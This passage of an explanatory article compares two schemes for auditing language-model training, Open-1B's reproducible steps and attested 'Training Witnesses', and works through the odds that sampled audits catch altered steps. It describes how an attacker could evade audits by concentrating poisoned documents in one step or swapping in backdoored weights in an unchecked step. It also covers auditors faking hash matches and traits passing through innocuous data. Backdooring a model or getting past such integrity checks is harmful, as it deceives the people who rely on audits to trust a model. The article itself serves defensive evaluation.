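The paper mentions a safer alternative, proving cryptographically that the program ran correctly, but uses obfuscation because it is faster. Trusted hardware of the kind used for attestable builds might also work, if it could protect the GPUs as well as the program. As it stands, the system seems well suited to its main purpose of keeping researchers honest about what they trained on. It would provide weak evidence about a company or government with a strong reason to cheat and the skill to reverse-engineer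 the program.

| | Open-1B | Training Witnesses |
|---|---|---|
| Who repeats the steps | Anyone, after the training | A program on the trainer's machines, during the training |
| Share of steps repeated | All of them, if there are enough auditors | 1% in the researchers' tests |
| Running time compared with ordinary training | 5.2 to 6.8 times, without hashing | At most 1.19 times in the largest test |
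| Does the trainer have to publish the data? | Yes | No |
| What users have to trust | RepOps, and enough honest auditors | That the trainer can't forge or alter the program |

### How many steps are enough

If somebody checks only some of the steps, an altered one can escape. Suppose a run has N steps, of which an attacker altered k, and an auditor checks m steps chosen at random. The chance that the auditor misses a single altered step is

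1 − m/N.

For k altered steps, the chance of missing all of them is approximately

(1 − m/N)<sup>k</sup>.

The table uses Open-1B's 80,957 steps.

| Steps checked | Chance of missing 1 altered step | Chance of missing all of 1,000 altered steps |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.9% | 29% |
| 810 (1%) | 99.0% | 0.004% |
| 8,096 (10%) | 90.0% | Practically zero |
| 76,909 (95%) | 5.0% | Practically zero |

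An auditor who checks a small sample of training steps will probably catch an attacker who interferes throughout the training. If 1,000 steps were altered, checking about 240 steps gives a 95% chance of finding at least one of them. But the auditor has to check 95% of the run to have the same chance of finding a single altered step.

The chance of catching poisoned data depends on how many training steps contain it. If someone put each of the 250 poisoned documents mentioned earlier in a different step, checking 1% of steps would miss them all only 8% of the time. But a typical Open-1B step covers about 4.7 million tokens, enough to hold all 250 documents. If they were all in one step, the same check would miss them 99% of the time. Liu and Sharma report that their system detects any harmful amount of added data with near certainty, but they spread the additions evenly across training.

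Concentrating the documents might not work, because a model could forget a backdoor it was trained on in only one step. But an attacker who controls the training doesn't need documents, and could use one unchecked step to replace the weights with those of a model that already has the backdoor. A sudden, large change in the weights between two of Open-1B's published checkpoints would look suspicious, but a small edit would not.

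Only checking every step rules this out. Open-1B makes that possible if somebody organizes the work. The run has about 810 stretches of 100 steps, so 810 volunteers with an H100 each could cover nearly all of it in little more than a day if each took a different stretch. If volunteers picked single steps at random instead, they would need about 960,000 audits on average to cover every step. Users would also have to trust the volunteers, because a lazy or dishonest one could copy the published hash and report a match without rerunning any steps.

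### Honest training on harmful data

If volunteers check every step of Open-1B's training and every hash matches, then the model learned only from the declared data. If that data included a poisoned web page, the model learned from that page too, and the audit reproduced its effect.

Open-1B's dataset contains 332 million documents, too many for any team to read, and about 80% of its tokens are web text. Donaghy and colleagues drew the documents from four public collections and relied mostly on the filters that the collections' creators had already applied. They added three filters of their own, which removed empty documents, web pages with a low score for educational value, and code files that were too large or had the wrong licence. None of these three filters checks for attacks. 250 poisoned documents would be fewer than one in a million.

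Reading all the training data might not be enough either, because data can give a model a trait that a reader might not notice. In 2025, researchers made a model prefer owls and had it write lists of numbers. A second copy of the original model, trained on these lists, also came to prefer owls, although the lists never mentioned them. The effect depended on the two models having the same starting point.

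An audit establishes which documents a model saw but not what it learned from them, so Donaghy and colleagues go too far when they say that an audit lets people be certain which biases a model may have. Open-1B is also a base model, which continues text and has not been trained as a chat assistant. Turning it into one would require further training, which would need a separate audit.

A complete audit would still make a poisoned document much easier to investigate once someone found it. Training used only about 89% of the dataset, so the document may never have been used. If it was, researchers could find the exact training step from the document's position in the sequence, then compare the checkpoints from just before and after that step to see what changed. If the training data were secret, they could only ask the developer.
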